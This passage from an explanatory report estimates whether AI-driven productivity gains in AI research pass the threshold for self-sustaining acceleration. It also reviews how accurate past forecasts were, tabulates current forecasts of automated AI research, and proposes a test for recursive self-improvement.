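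The team then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). To meet the 15% threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

This result depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, and research input still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would meet. But the 9% applies only to people's work. If labour has an exponent of 0.33, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research input only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, which again falls short of the threshold.

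An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to come close to the threshold.

Spending data would provide another way to estimate u. The team shows that, if companies divide their budgets efficiently, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers multiplied by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Older studies imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, spending the whole budget that way would barely be enough. No company publishes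 the share it spends on running AI researchers.

Besides spending data, the team wants companies to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and what share of technical advances AI produces. That share would be a much more direct measure of progress than the share of code AI produces. To learn how far compute limits research, managers could be asked how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would be cheaper than the randomised experiments Ho and Whitfill propose.

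Data on different kinds of improvement would also help, because a speed-up may be temporary. For example, if two processes each use half of a model's computing power and AI researchers can improve only one of them, even cutting that one's use to zero would only double overall efficiency. OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest that such bottlenecks are likely, at least for now.

Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes these releases as patchy and concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

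### What forecasters got right and wrong

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

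Benchmark scores typically follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. In the steep middle of the curve, a moderate error about capability can become a very large error about the score, so missing a score by so much doesn't mean that a forecaster misjudged the pace of research by the same amount.

Forecasts that proved too low also don't show that progress is feeding on itself, because forecasters may have underestimated research input rather than the progress each unit of it produces. Superforecasters underestimated revenue too. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Higher revenue can pay for more chips and researchers, which would speed up progress even if returns to research were falling.

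Current forecasts of automated research predict different things, and few of them state what they assume about returns:

| Source | Forecast or result | Assumption about returns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None stated |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 | Recent trends continue |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that can build its own successor | None needed |
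| METR's 2025 forecasting study | Chance of effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Implicit in each forecast |
| Chan and colleagues | Tenfold pace about 1.5 years after full automation | r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Acceleration probably not self-sustaining yet | r of about 1 |
| Tadepalli | Explosion in 49% of simulations, with no date | r for efficiency of 1.07, with a wide range |

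Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report both Clark's forecast and the METR study.

The first three forecasts could all come true without an explosion, because an AI could build its own successor even if each new generation were harder to improve than the last. Forecasters in the METR study predicted the pace itself, so they had to take diminishing returns into account. They answered in August 2025, before most of the increase in AI-led research, and superforecasters have since proved too cautious about AI in general. Both are reasons to expect higher forecasts today, but Todd's results can't show how much higher.

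A company could run a better test by giving successive models the same research budget and the task of improving their own training, then comparing how much each one achieves. This would test for recursive self-improvement, which *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines as a sequence of systems in which each helps build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.
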